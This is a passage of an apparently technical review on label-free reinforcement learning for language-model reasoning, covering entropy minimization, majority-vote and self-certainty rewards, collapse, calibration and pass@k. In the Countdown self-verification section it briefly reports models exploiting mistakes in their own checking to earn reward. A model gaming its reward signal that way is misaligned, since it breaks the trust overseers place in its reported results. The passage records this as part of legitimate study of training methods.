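where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ sets the strength of the shared part. In a language model, v might represent a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

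For each question, the model samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. If p is the chance of answering +, all three are + with probability p³, and the update then raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p. All three are − with probability (1 − p)³, and the update then lowers it in proportion to p. The effects of the split votes cancel on average, which leaves an expected push of

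F = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below, so for each question, training raises the probability of the answer that is already more likely.

The shared parameter v receives the sum of the pushes from all the questions. Suppose + has a probability of 0.62 on half the questions, and − has the same probability on the other half. Their pushes on v cancel. Now suppose chance moves v slightly towards +, so that the probability of + rises to 0.64 on the first half and the probability of − falls to 0.60 on the second. The first half then pushes v towards + with a strength of 0.065, while the second half pushes back with only 0.048. The net push moves v further towards +, and the imbalance grows.

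If the questions start at 0.90 instead, the same kind of shift takes the two halves to about 0.92 and 0.88, and the pushes become 0.062 and 0.080. The push is now stronger on the second half, so the imbalance shrinks. The imbalance grows when the starting probability is below about 0.79 and shrinks when it is above, so a model is vulnerable while it is still undecided on many questions.

The number of questions matters because each one gets only a 1/N share of the training signal for its own parameter, while v gets a contribution from every question. With more questions, each takes longer to settle, and the imbalance has more time to grow. Ding derives an approximate critical number

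N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, F(a) is the push at the starting level of confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Above this number, all the questions tend to converge on one answer.

With λ = 0.1, a starting confidence of 62 per cent, and a value of 2.6 for ln(1/δ) fitted to simulations, the formula gives a threshold of about 510 questions. The threshold in simulations was 536, and it rose to 8,740 when the starting confidence was raised to 75 per cent. In runs above the threshold, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, the level of chance.

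This agrees with a pattern in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, where training on 128 problems or fewer was stable and training on 512 or more led to collapse. It also complicates the argument about starting entropy. An uncertain model can gain more from sharpening, but it also has more undecided questions that a shared bias can push toward wrong answers. High entropy could therefore cause both a larger early gain and an earlier collapse.

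Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. In one version, a constraint on the output removed any update that would push every question towards the same answer, and that version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias almost every run failed. This is direct evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

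Predicting collapse was harder. Measurements of the untrained network ranked runs by risk fairly well, but a forecast based on them was right in only 71 per cent of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. One network that looked almost completely safe at the start collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The forecasts were unreliable partly because training changes how strongly the questions affect one another. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern replaced it.

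Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, and the theory covers majority voting, not entropy rewards. The same reasoning might apply even more strongly to entropy. Under majority voting, questions with different most common answers push a shared bias in opposite directions, at least at first. Repeating a predictable phrase raises the average certainty of a response to almost any question, so under an entropy reward the questions would all push the bias in the same direction.

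The number of training questions can't explain every decline. One-shot entropy minimization uses a single question, far below any such threshold, yet accuracy on other problems falls after about step 10. The damage in this case must come from how that question's updates affect the rest of the model, and the high learning rate may make it worse. Repeating the experiment at several learning rates, and following each run well past its peak, would show whether a lower learning rate prevents the decline or only delays it.

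## Where is certainty training still useful?

Collapse does less harm when a model trains on few questions or for few steps. Researchers have used the time a model takes to collapse as a measurement, and have redesigned certainty rewards to delay collapse.

### Small sets of questions

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested how the number of training questions affects collapse. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 competition problems, with majority voting as the reward. Each run made 600 updates with 32 questions per update, so the model saw the smallest subset 600 times and the largest little more than once. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The 32- and 512-question results were the same across three random seeds.

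The researchers suggest that a model trained on few questions overfits to them locally without changing its general behaviour. They cite the KL divergence from the original model, which reached only 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. But they measured it on the training questions, where even a local change would be large. Testing whether the change is local requires measuring the divergence on other questions, where it should be small. Ding instead attributes the threshold to a bias that the questions share.

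Someone adapting a model to a particular test also has only a small set of questions. The researchers trained the same model on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, without answers. Its accuracy on those problems rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on the 2024 AIME, which was not in the training data. When they used the same procedure on about 17,000 problems, accuracy showed the usual rise and fall.

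They then made the training questions as unfavourable as they could. They sampled 64 responses to each problem and picked 32 problems where the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40 per cent of the responses. Each vote during training used only eight responses, so one or two votes were correct early on, but none were after about 100 steps. The model still improved on AIME and AMC.

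Those gains can't come from learning right answers to the training problems. Better formatting or another side effect of training could explain them. Using a small training set seems to preserve the model's other abilities, but the model's answers to the set itself can still get worse. Anyone who trained on those 32 problems in order to answer them would get almost every answer wrong, including some that the untrained model occasionally got right.

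When the majority answer is more often right, training on a test's questions can raise the accuracy of a model's single responses above that of its original majority vote. The most common of 1,024 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8 per cent of the problems in one test. After 100 passes over the questions with majority voting as the reward, 68.1 per cent of the model's single responses were right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 37.3 and 48.9 per cent. If training had only made the models settle on their original majority answers, accuracy would not have risen above that of the original vote, so the updates must have changed some majorities. The paper concludes that the models became more capable. But these models' scores also rise with random rewards, and training could have changed some of the votes by correcting how the models behave on tests.

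(The paper labels the test as the 2024 AIME, but it was probably AMC. A vote between two responses is no more accurate than a single response, and for the 7-billion-parameter model that vote scored 33.2. Agarwal and colleagues measured 31.3 for this model on AMC and 15.6 on AIME.)

### Collapse as a measurement

A model whose favoured answers are mostly right should be able to train on its own votes for longer before collapsing. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* uses this to predict how much a model will gain from training with correct answers. Its indicator, the Model Collapse Step, is the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1 per cent during majority-vote training.

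Reward accuracy is the share of responses whose voting reward matches the reward they would get from a check against the correct answer. If all eight responses to a question agree on a wrong answer, each gets a reward of 1 when it should get 0, so reward accuracy is zero. If they give eight different wrong answers, the one chosen by the vote wrongly gets 1 and the other seven correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 7/8. Low reward accuracy is therefore a sign that responses agree on wrong answers, not just that many answers are wrong.

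Across seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later gained more on the 2024 AIME after one training pass through about 17,000 problems with correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

With settings that hasten collapse, the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps before collapsing. Given the wide gap between 22 and 112, much of the correlation could come from the difference between two groups of models, and the indicator might be less helpful for choosing between similar ones. Comparing models of different sizes may also be a problem. In another experiment in the paper, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, so the indicator would rank the smaller model higher.

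The paper calculates a total of 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs, a 5.6-fold reduction. That calculation assumes 32 questions per update. With the 64 listed in the default settings, the reduction would be 2.8-fold.

The paper also describes the indicator as needing no correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy requires them, even though the training doesn't. Someone who has the answers could instead train on them briefly and measure the gain directly, so the indicator needs to beat that alternative too.

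### Entropy minimization as a baseline

Agarwal and colleagues proposed using entropy minimization as a baseline for new training methods. Entropy minimization uses no information about correctness, so comparing a new reward with it shows more clearly what the reward contributes than comparing with the untrained model does. In their MATH500 results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO with correct answers scored only 1.0 point higher than EM-RL-token, an entropy-minimization method.

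Some later papers make this kind of comparison. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) uses Intuitor as the "canonical entropy-minimization method", and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also compares its method with Intuitor. But Intuitor rewards self-certainty, which can rank responses differently from entropy. Both papers also propose label-free rewards, for which a certainty baseline is the obvious choice. Adding such a baseline would change more in research on correct-answer rewards, where methods are usually compared with the untrained model or another labelled method.

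### Rewarding certainty more selectively

Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), the method that Lu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, keeps self-certainty as its signal but changes how it becomes a reward. In Intuitor's average, a few extremely certain tokens can outweigh many uncertain ones. SIF instead compares responses at several levels of certainty:

1. The model writes eight responses to a question, and the software discards any with fewer than 550 tokens.
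2. For each remaining response, the software sorts the tokens from most to least certain and averages the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly over the ranking.
3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response that beats at least three-quarters of the others gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
5. GRPO updates the model on these rewards, skipping any question where they are all the same.

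Suppose two 1,000-token responses are each divided into ten equal windows. Response A scores 10 points higher than response B in the three most certain windows and 2 points lower in the other seven. A's average is 1.6 points higher, so it would rank higher under Intuitor. Under SIF, the comparison counts for neither response, because A wins three windows and B wins seven, both short of the required eight.

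Lu and colleagues trained three small models on the MATH training problems and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the final SIF checkpoint and, for each other method, the checkpoint with the best validation score.

| Model | Untrained | Intuitor | SIF | Majority voting | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
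| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 43.8 |

SIF beats Intuitor by 4.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but by only 1.3 and 1.8 on the other two models. On both Qwen models it also beats training on correct answers, which is surprising because its reward contains no information about correctness. The baseline trained on correct answers may be weak. It brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 67.8 on MATH500, while the same model reached 73.6 in the earlier experiment with a single labelled question. The two evaluations may differ, however. Lu and colleagues list only one random seed.

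SIF's clearer benefit is that it keeps most of its gains. Between the middle and the end of training, accuracy on the training batches fell from 68.6 to 24.6 per cent with Intuitor, but only from 75.2 to 71.1 per cent with SIF.

Lu and colleagues tested whether simpler changes would also prevent collapse. When they gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty and 0 to the other six, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the MATH test problems peaked at 75.9 per cent at step 20, then fell to 65.5 per cent by step 40 and 6.1 per cent by step 115. Randomly discarding up to 40 per cent of the responses didn't prevent collapse either.

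These runs cast doubt on a shorter experiment in the same paper, in which Lu and colleagues removed SIF's windows and length limit and rewarded any response whose average self-certainty beat at least three-quarters of the others. With eight responses, this always rewards the top two, so it is the same reward that later collapsed. Yet after 40 steps of training on test questions, the model averaged 46.8 per cent on five benchmarks, close to the 47.2 per cent with full SIF. Forty steps are evidently too few to show whether a reward is stable. Adding only the length limit to the top-two reward and training for 115 steps would show how much the windows contribute, because the limit alone removes the incentive for very short replies.

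SIF also tests certainty rewards in a longer test-time run. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 80 steps on the questions from seven benchmarks, without the answers. Its average pass@1 rose by 13.2 points and its pass@8 by 4.8. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already trained to write long solutions, the gains were 6.3 and 3.9. Both measures ended higher than they started on every benchmark, but some scores had fallen from their peak. On JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's pass@1 rose from 12.1 to 17.3 by step 30 and then fell to 15.5.

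### Combining certainty with agreement

Joarder and colleagues keep Intuitor's self-certainty reward and add a second reward, the share of responses that give the same final answer. In their experiments, each reward failed when used alone, with self-certainty leading to templates of about 100 tokens and agreement leading to longer responses and rising entropy.

The two rewards have very different scales, since a share lies between 0 and 1 and self-certainty can exceed 50. When Joarder and colleagues simply added them, self-certainty dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten. They therefore normalized each reward within the group of responses before averaging them.

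This combination still broke down around step 240, so they added a penalty called KL-Cov. For each token, the software subtracts the batch average from the log-probability, subtracts the average advantage from the token's advantage, and multiplies the two differences. A large positive product usually marks a likely token that the update would make more likely, or an unlikely one that it would make less likely, and both changes lower entropy. The penalty discourages large changes to the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest products and leaves the rest to the ordinary GRPO update.

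Over 340 steps, or nearly six passes through the MATH training problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept about 89 per cent of its peak accuracy on GSM8K. With either reward alone, accuracy fell to zero. The abstract claims only that the method substantially delays collapse, and the title now has "Collapse-Resistant" where an earlier version had "Collapse-free".

Neither method has been shown to remove the decline. SIF's main runs lasted 115 steps, a single pass through the data, and accuracy was already slipping. The most stable run in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed, though at a third of the peak learning rate that the two newer methods use. Both newer methods also steadily reduce the learning rate during training, so accuracy may level off partly because the last updates are very small. Intuitor collapsed under the same schedule, so the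 newer methods do improve on it, but a longer run at a constant learning rate would be a harder test.

According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), it is still unclear, even for a single problem, which remedies prevent collapse and how strong they must be. The strength needed for some remedies changes with the learning rate or as the model trains, so a setting that works in one experiment may fail in another.

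Entropy can also be used alongside a reward for correct answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts these uses in a separate category because entropy supplements the correctness signal rather than replacing it. For example, *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains on problems with known answers but uses entropy to rank responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. A response ranks above another if its most uncertain tokens have higher entropy but its average entropy is lower. This rewards uncertainty at a few decision points, which plain entropy minimization would reduce.

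### Checking by computation

A reward can depend on correctness without an answer key if checking an answer is easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tests this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 4, 6 and 25 and the target is 49, finding 4 × 6 + 25 takes some search, but checking it takes only one multiplication and one addition.

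The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model proposed an expression, then a second prompt asked it to check whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. The reward depended on that verdict. For comparison, they trained other copies with average log-probability as the reward, and others with rewards from a program that scored each expression correctly.

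Both models reached higher accuracy on 1,000 separate puzzles with self-verification than with the log-probability reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy fell as the models began to exploit mistakes in the self-verification. It recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Reward accuracy did not recover in this way with the certainty rewards in the paper's other experiments.

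In self-verification, the model did the checking arithmetic itself, so the reward came entirely from its own outputs, although the paper classifies it as external. The reward's reliability depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two checking prompts, while the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B improved with both, from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

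## What does a reward for correct answers add?

A reward for correct answers can add very little over a short training run. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in mathematics, the best form of entropy minimization scored within about a point of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When the model's preferred answer is right, rewarding certainty and rewarding correctness favour the same responses, so any advantage of rewarding correctness has to come mainly from questions where the preferred answer is wrong.

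### Votes and answer keys on the same problems

Majority voting allows the cleanest comparison with a reward for correct answers, because both give each response a reward of 0 or 1. An experiment can therefore change only the source of the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared the two on the same problems. With voting, accuracy was similar at first but later declined, and entropy fell faster.

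If the most common answer is right, both rewards are identical for every response, and so are the updates. They differ when it is wrong. Suppose five of eight responses give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20, and the right answer is 15. GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Answer | Responses | Advantage from voting | Advantage from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
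| 15 (right) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 20 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

When the most common answer is wrong, training on the majority vote makes that answer more likely and the right one rarer, so the next vote is even more likely to be wrong. Rewarding answers that match the answer key instead makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely.

The answer key helps only if the model sometimes finds the right answer. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, the question provides no learning signal for GRPO. If each response has a 0.01 probability of being right, about 8 per cent of groups contain a right answer. The key also applies only to the final answer. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces a mistaken step if the response still ends correctly.

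*ETR* (2026) uses an entropy-based reward that favours reasoning that becomes more certain from step to step, and its full method adds a reward for correct answers. Without the correctness reward, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still wrote short solutions, but its accuracy dropped substantially, to 65.0 per cent on AMC.

### Opposite pushes on the same token

The difference also appears at a single token position. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the least likely leads to the right answer. A gradient step to lower entropy makes the most likely token even more likely, changing the three logits by +0.17, −0.05 and −0.12 times the step size. With a reward for correct answers, the average policy-gradient update shifts probability to the least likely token instead, changing the logits by −0.10, −0.06 and +0.16 times the step size.

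Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derive how each sampled token updates the logits. If the token has probability p and its response has advantage A, the update changes the token's logit in proportion to A(1 − p) and every other token's logit in proportion to −A times that other token's probability. A negative advantage therefore lowers the sampled token's logit and raises the logits of all the alternatives, whether or not any of them is right.

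The factor 1 − p also makes the logits of rare tokens move more when the model samples them. At the same advantage, the logit of a token with probability 0.1 moves 90 times as far as that of a token with probability 0.99. This may be one reason training on correct answers changes relatively few tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the updates concentrate on low-probability tokens, and that replacing a small number of tokens is enough to recover the trained model's accuracy. Choosing those tokens by the signed change in their log-probability took fewer replacements than choosing them by entropy, which suggests that the direction of a change matters more than how uncertain the model was.

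Rewarding correct answers can also reverse choices the model was confident about. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares next-token distributions before and after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Positions where the distribution barely changed mostly had low entropy before training, but those where it changed a lot included both uncertain and confident ones. An entropy loss can reverse a confident choice only indirectly, through parameters that positions share.

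### Can accuracy rise without a fall in entropy?

Rewarding correct answers usually lowers entropy too, so its gains might come from the same sharpening. Jin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and controlling entropy in different ways. In one run, they added a bonus for high entropy whenever the model's entropy fell below its starting value of about 0.37. Another run trained only on tokens with positive advantages, and a third only on tokens with negative advantages. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests, in per cent.

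| Training | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| GRPO with entropy held near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4 |
| GRPO without clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 |

Entropy varies sixtyfold among the trained models, but accuracy varies by only about three points. The model whose entropy stayed near its starting value gained as much accuracy as the one whose entropy collapsed. A reward for correct answers can therefore improve a model without making it much more certain, which an entropy objective can't do because it trains the model to be more certain.

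The run with only negative advantages is the most informative. It made wrong responses less likely without directly reinforcing right ones, and the model gained 22 points even though its entropy more than doubled. But this is a Qwen2.5-Math model, and a smaller one from the same family also improved when researchers trained it only to be less certain. Some of the gain could therefore come from correcting poor test behaviour. That probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because the model reached 76.6 per cent on MATH500, while the untrained model scores about 64 per cent with a better prompt. A control run that penalized randomly chosen responses would show how much of the gain depends on penalizing the wrong ones.

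Lower entropy did go with better coding results, although the model trained only on mathematics. The model scored 12.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench after ordinary GRPO and 6.3 per cent when its entropy stayed near the starting value. Across training, the rank correlation between entropy and LiveCodeBench accuracy was −0.89, while the correlations for the mathematics tests were mostly close to zero. Greater certainty may therefore account for some of the transfer from mathematics to code. Zhao and colleagues also saw this transfer with Intuitor.

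### Why entropy usually falls anyway

The covariance between correctness and log-probability determines whether sharpening raises accuracy on a question. It also determines what a reward for correct answers does to entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, explain a formula by Cui and colleagues for the change in entropy after one update. With the step size η written out, it is

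ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(y), A(y))

where π(y) is the probability of response y and A(y) is its advantage. If right responses tend to be more probable than wrong ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If right responses tend to be rarer, entropy rises. Training on correct answers thus sharpens the distribution on questions where sharpening would help and flattens it where sharpening would hurt. Entropy minimization sharpens it in both cases.

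Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give a similar account for individual tokens. Raising one token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), and raises entropy if it is below. This is the same threshold that decides which logits an entropy loss raises. Lowering a logit has the reverse effect, which gives four cases:

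| | Token above the threshold | Token below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Response has a positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Response has a negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

A GRPO update moves every logit at a position, so the exact threshold shifts slightly. For the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), reinforcing the most likely token lowers entropy by about 0.12 nats per unit of step size. Reinforcing the second or third token raises it by about 0.10 or 0.16, respectively. These changes cancel when weighted by how often the model samples each token, so an unclipped reward unrelated to the tokens would leave entropy unchanged on average.

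Wang and colleagues checked the four cases by training Qwen2.5 instruct models on selected tokens. In correct responses, updating only the above-threshold tokens lowered entropy, and updating only the below-threshold tokens raised it. In incorrect responses, both effects reversed. The theory predicted the direction of change in these runs, even though it treats each position separately and a real model shares parameters between positions.

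In ordinary training, the cases that lower entropy outweigh the others because models tend to reach correct answers through fairly probable responses. As those responses become more probable, they supply more of the positive advantages. This explanation fits Jin and colleagues' finding that entropy collapsed furthest when they trained with only positive advantages.

Some of the fall in entropy comes from GRPO's clipping rule and has little to do with correct answers. The rule's upper limit mostly blocks probability increases for unlikely tokens in rewarded responses, and those increases would have raised entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit from 0.2 to 0.28, their model had about 30 times as much entropy. Clipping also lowers entropy under random rewards, where the covariance formula predicts no change. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement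 Learning* (2025) treats this fall as what consistently drives training with random rewards, which conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that lower entropy alone isn't enough.

### Which uncertainty disappears?

Entropy can fall by the same amount whether a model loses right responses or wrong ones. Suppose a model has 20 equally likely responses to a question, ten right and ten wrong. Its entropy is log 20, or 3.00 nats. Removing either group of ten lowers entropy to 2.30 nats, but accuracy rises to 100 per cent if training removes the wrong responses and drops to zero if it removes the right ones. An entropy objective scores these two outcomes equally, while a reward for correct answers gives the first the highest score and the second the lowest.

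Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, express this as an exact decomposition. If a response is right with probability p, then

H(response) = H(right or wrong) + p H(right responses) + (1 − p) H(wrong responses)

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 problems with six different algorithms, all of which rewarded correct answers. Entropy did not predict which algorithm would do best. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model answered 71.0 per cent of MATH500 problems correctly with greedy decoding. The best score at that size was 77.2 per cent. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between algorithms may not be reliable.

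The same experiments provide some of the most direct support for certainty rewards. Wrong responses had higher average token entropy than right ones in all 12 comparisons. This could be because hard questions produce both more errors and more uncertainty, so Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions with at least eight right and eight wrong responses. The confidence intervals still excluded equal entropy in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Certainty therefore helps distinguish right from wrong responses to the *same* question, which is necessary for training that compares responses within a group.

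One run also showed that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee stable training. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps of training with the Clip-Cov algorithm. Responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Once almost every response in a group was wrong, the rewards no longer differed and could not help the model recover. The reward collapsed along with accuracy, so anyone monitoring it could have seen the failure, whereas under voting a model can collapse while its reward is close to the maximum.

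### Does the shape of the logits show which training is better?

Gao and colleagues found that one-shot entropy minimization raised the skewness of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pooled logits, while reinforcement learning lowered it. Skewness is positive when a distribution has a long tail of high values. In a model trained with both, it was 1.54 after entropy minimization and 1.47 after reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers lowers the logits of tokens that the model favours but that lead to wrong answers. They also argue that the rise in skewness is preferable because it gives the model more high-probability paths to sample from.

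The suggestion about favoured tokens is consistent with the gradient, but skewness can't establish it. Adding the same number to every logit at one position can change the pooled skewness without changing any probabilities. For example, if two positions both have logits of 2, 0 and 0, the pooled skewness is 0.71. Subtracting 2 from each logit at one of the positions lowers the skewness to 0.23 without changing the model's output. Also, most of the pooled logits belong to tokens that the model almost never samples.

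The claim that higher skewness is better also conflicts with other results. Entropy minimization concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so it should leave fewer likely paths, not more. When Gao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after entropy minimization, skewness fell while accuracy rose. Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning greatly lowered the same base model's entropy, so a fall in skewness doesn't show that a model has become less certain.

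### Overconfidence after training on correct answers

A reward for correct answers makes a model right more often, but it doesn't necessarily make the model's confidence more informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses a higher average log-probability per token, a measure of confidence, than incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues found that both averages were higher after GRPO and that the gap between them had narrowed.

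Adding a small reward for low entropy to GRPO strengthened both effects, and adding a reward for high entropy weakened them. This is the closest test of combining entropy minimization with a reward for correct answers, and the combination made the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether a response is right. But a narrower gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong responses doesn't prove that the model ranks them less accurately, because these averages can't exceed zero and get squeezed together as they approach it. A better measure would be the share of questions on which a right response has a higher average log-probability than a wrong one.

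*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME. GRPO raised the model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so most answers had nearly the same confidence, and confidence did little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

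The form of the reward is part of the cause. An ordinary correctness reward gives the model no reason to express doubt, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence and adds a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer stated with 90 per cent confidence loses 0.81, while one stated with 20 per cent confidence loses only 0.04. Adding this score improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. Training with an answer key can therefore improve calibration if the reward also scores the model's confidence.

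The choice of training algorithm also affects calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while PPO and RLOO gave well-calibrated ones. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation fixed the overconfidence. These were explicit predictions about chance events, so the result may not explain all the overconfidence in mathematics, where each question has a fixed answer.

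### The order of training

These changes in confidence may explain why, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning helped after entropy minimization but entropy minimization hurt after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, a model has less entropy left to remove, and its confidence may be a poorer guide to which responses are right. More sharpening then offers little benefit and can entrench mistakes. A reward for correct answers can still fix some of those mistakes, as long as the model sometimes produces a right response.

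The clearest example of harm is SimpleRL-Zoo, which lost 4.8 points after one-shot entropy minimization. All six of its test scores fell, with the largest losses on AMC (from 55.3 to 45.9) and Minerva (from 30.9 to 24.6). It lost only 1.1 points after entropy minimization on many questions, so much of the damage may come from the one-shot procedure.

Rewarding correct answers improves models even without entropy training, so the gain from doing it after entropy minimization doesn't show that entropy minimization is a useful first stage. To test this, researchers would need to compare reinforcement learning after entropy minimization with the same amount of reinforcement learning from the original model. If both reached the same accuracy, entropy minimization would at most have saved some labelled training.

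## How much of training with verifiable rewards is sharpening?

Entropy minimization uses no information about which answers are right, yet Agarwal and colleagues found that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics scores about as much as training on correct answers did. So the model could improve that much on those tests without such information, apart from the labelled problems they used to decide when to stop training. But training on correct answers may have reached the same score in a different way. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model on correct answers and held its entropy near the starting value, it reached the usual accuracy without becoming much more certain.

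The conclusion also doesn't extend to every model or to longer training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained far more from training on correct answers than from entropy minimization. The EM-RL runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show how much thousands of steps with correct answers could add.

### What counts as sharpening?

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as moving probability towards responses the model already favours. Many papers on RLVR use the word more loosely. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to search for information, uses it for any increase in the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce.

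The two meanings of sharpening differ when the right answer is rare. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and the right answer 2 per cent of the time. Sharpening in the strict sense makes the wrong answer more likely and nearly eliminates the right one. Training with a reward for correct answers can raise the probability of the right answer to 90 per cent. This is sharpening only in the loose sense, and "reweighting" is a clearer name for it.

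Most of the evidence on RLVR concerns whether it reweights answers the base model can already produce. If a trained model solves only problems that its base model could sometimes solve, its training may have added no new abilities. But certainty training might not have achieved the same result, because the answer key may have been needed to pick out the rare correct answers.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

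Researchers usually look for new abilities by comparing pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds. Suppose half the questions in a test are moderately hard, and the base model answers them correctly 30 per cent of the time. The other half are very hard, and it answers them correctly 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80 per cent and lowers the second to 0.1 per cent. Average pass@k, in per cent, is then:

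| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 41.9 | 54.6 | 86.3 | 99.7 |
| After training | 40.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 61.3 |

The trained model is two and a half times as accurate with one attempt, but with seven or more attempts it solves fewer of the questions.

Rewarding only correct answers can also have this effect. When a model answers a question correctly 2 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no right answer, so the question usually provides no training signal. Updates on easier questions still change the shared parameters, and they can make the approach that harder questions need even rarer.

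### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with verifiable rewards, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew up to 1,024 responses to each problem and counted it as solved if any response was correct. The trained models did better when few responses were drawn, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number grew. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 per cent with 128 responses per problem. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

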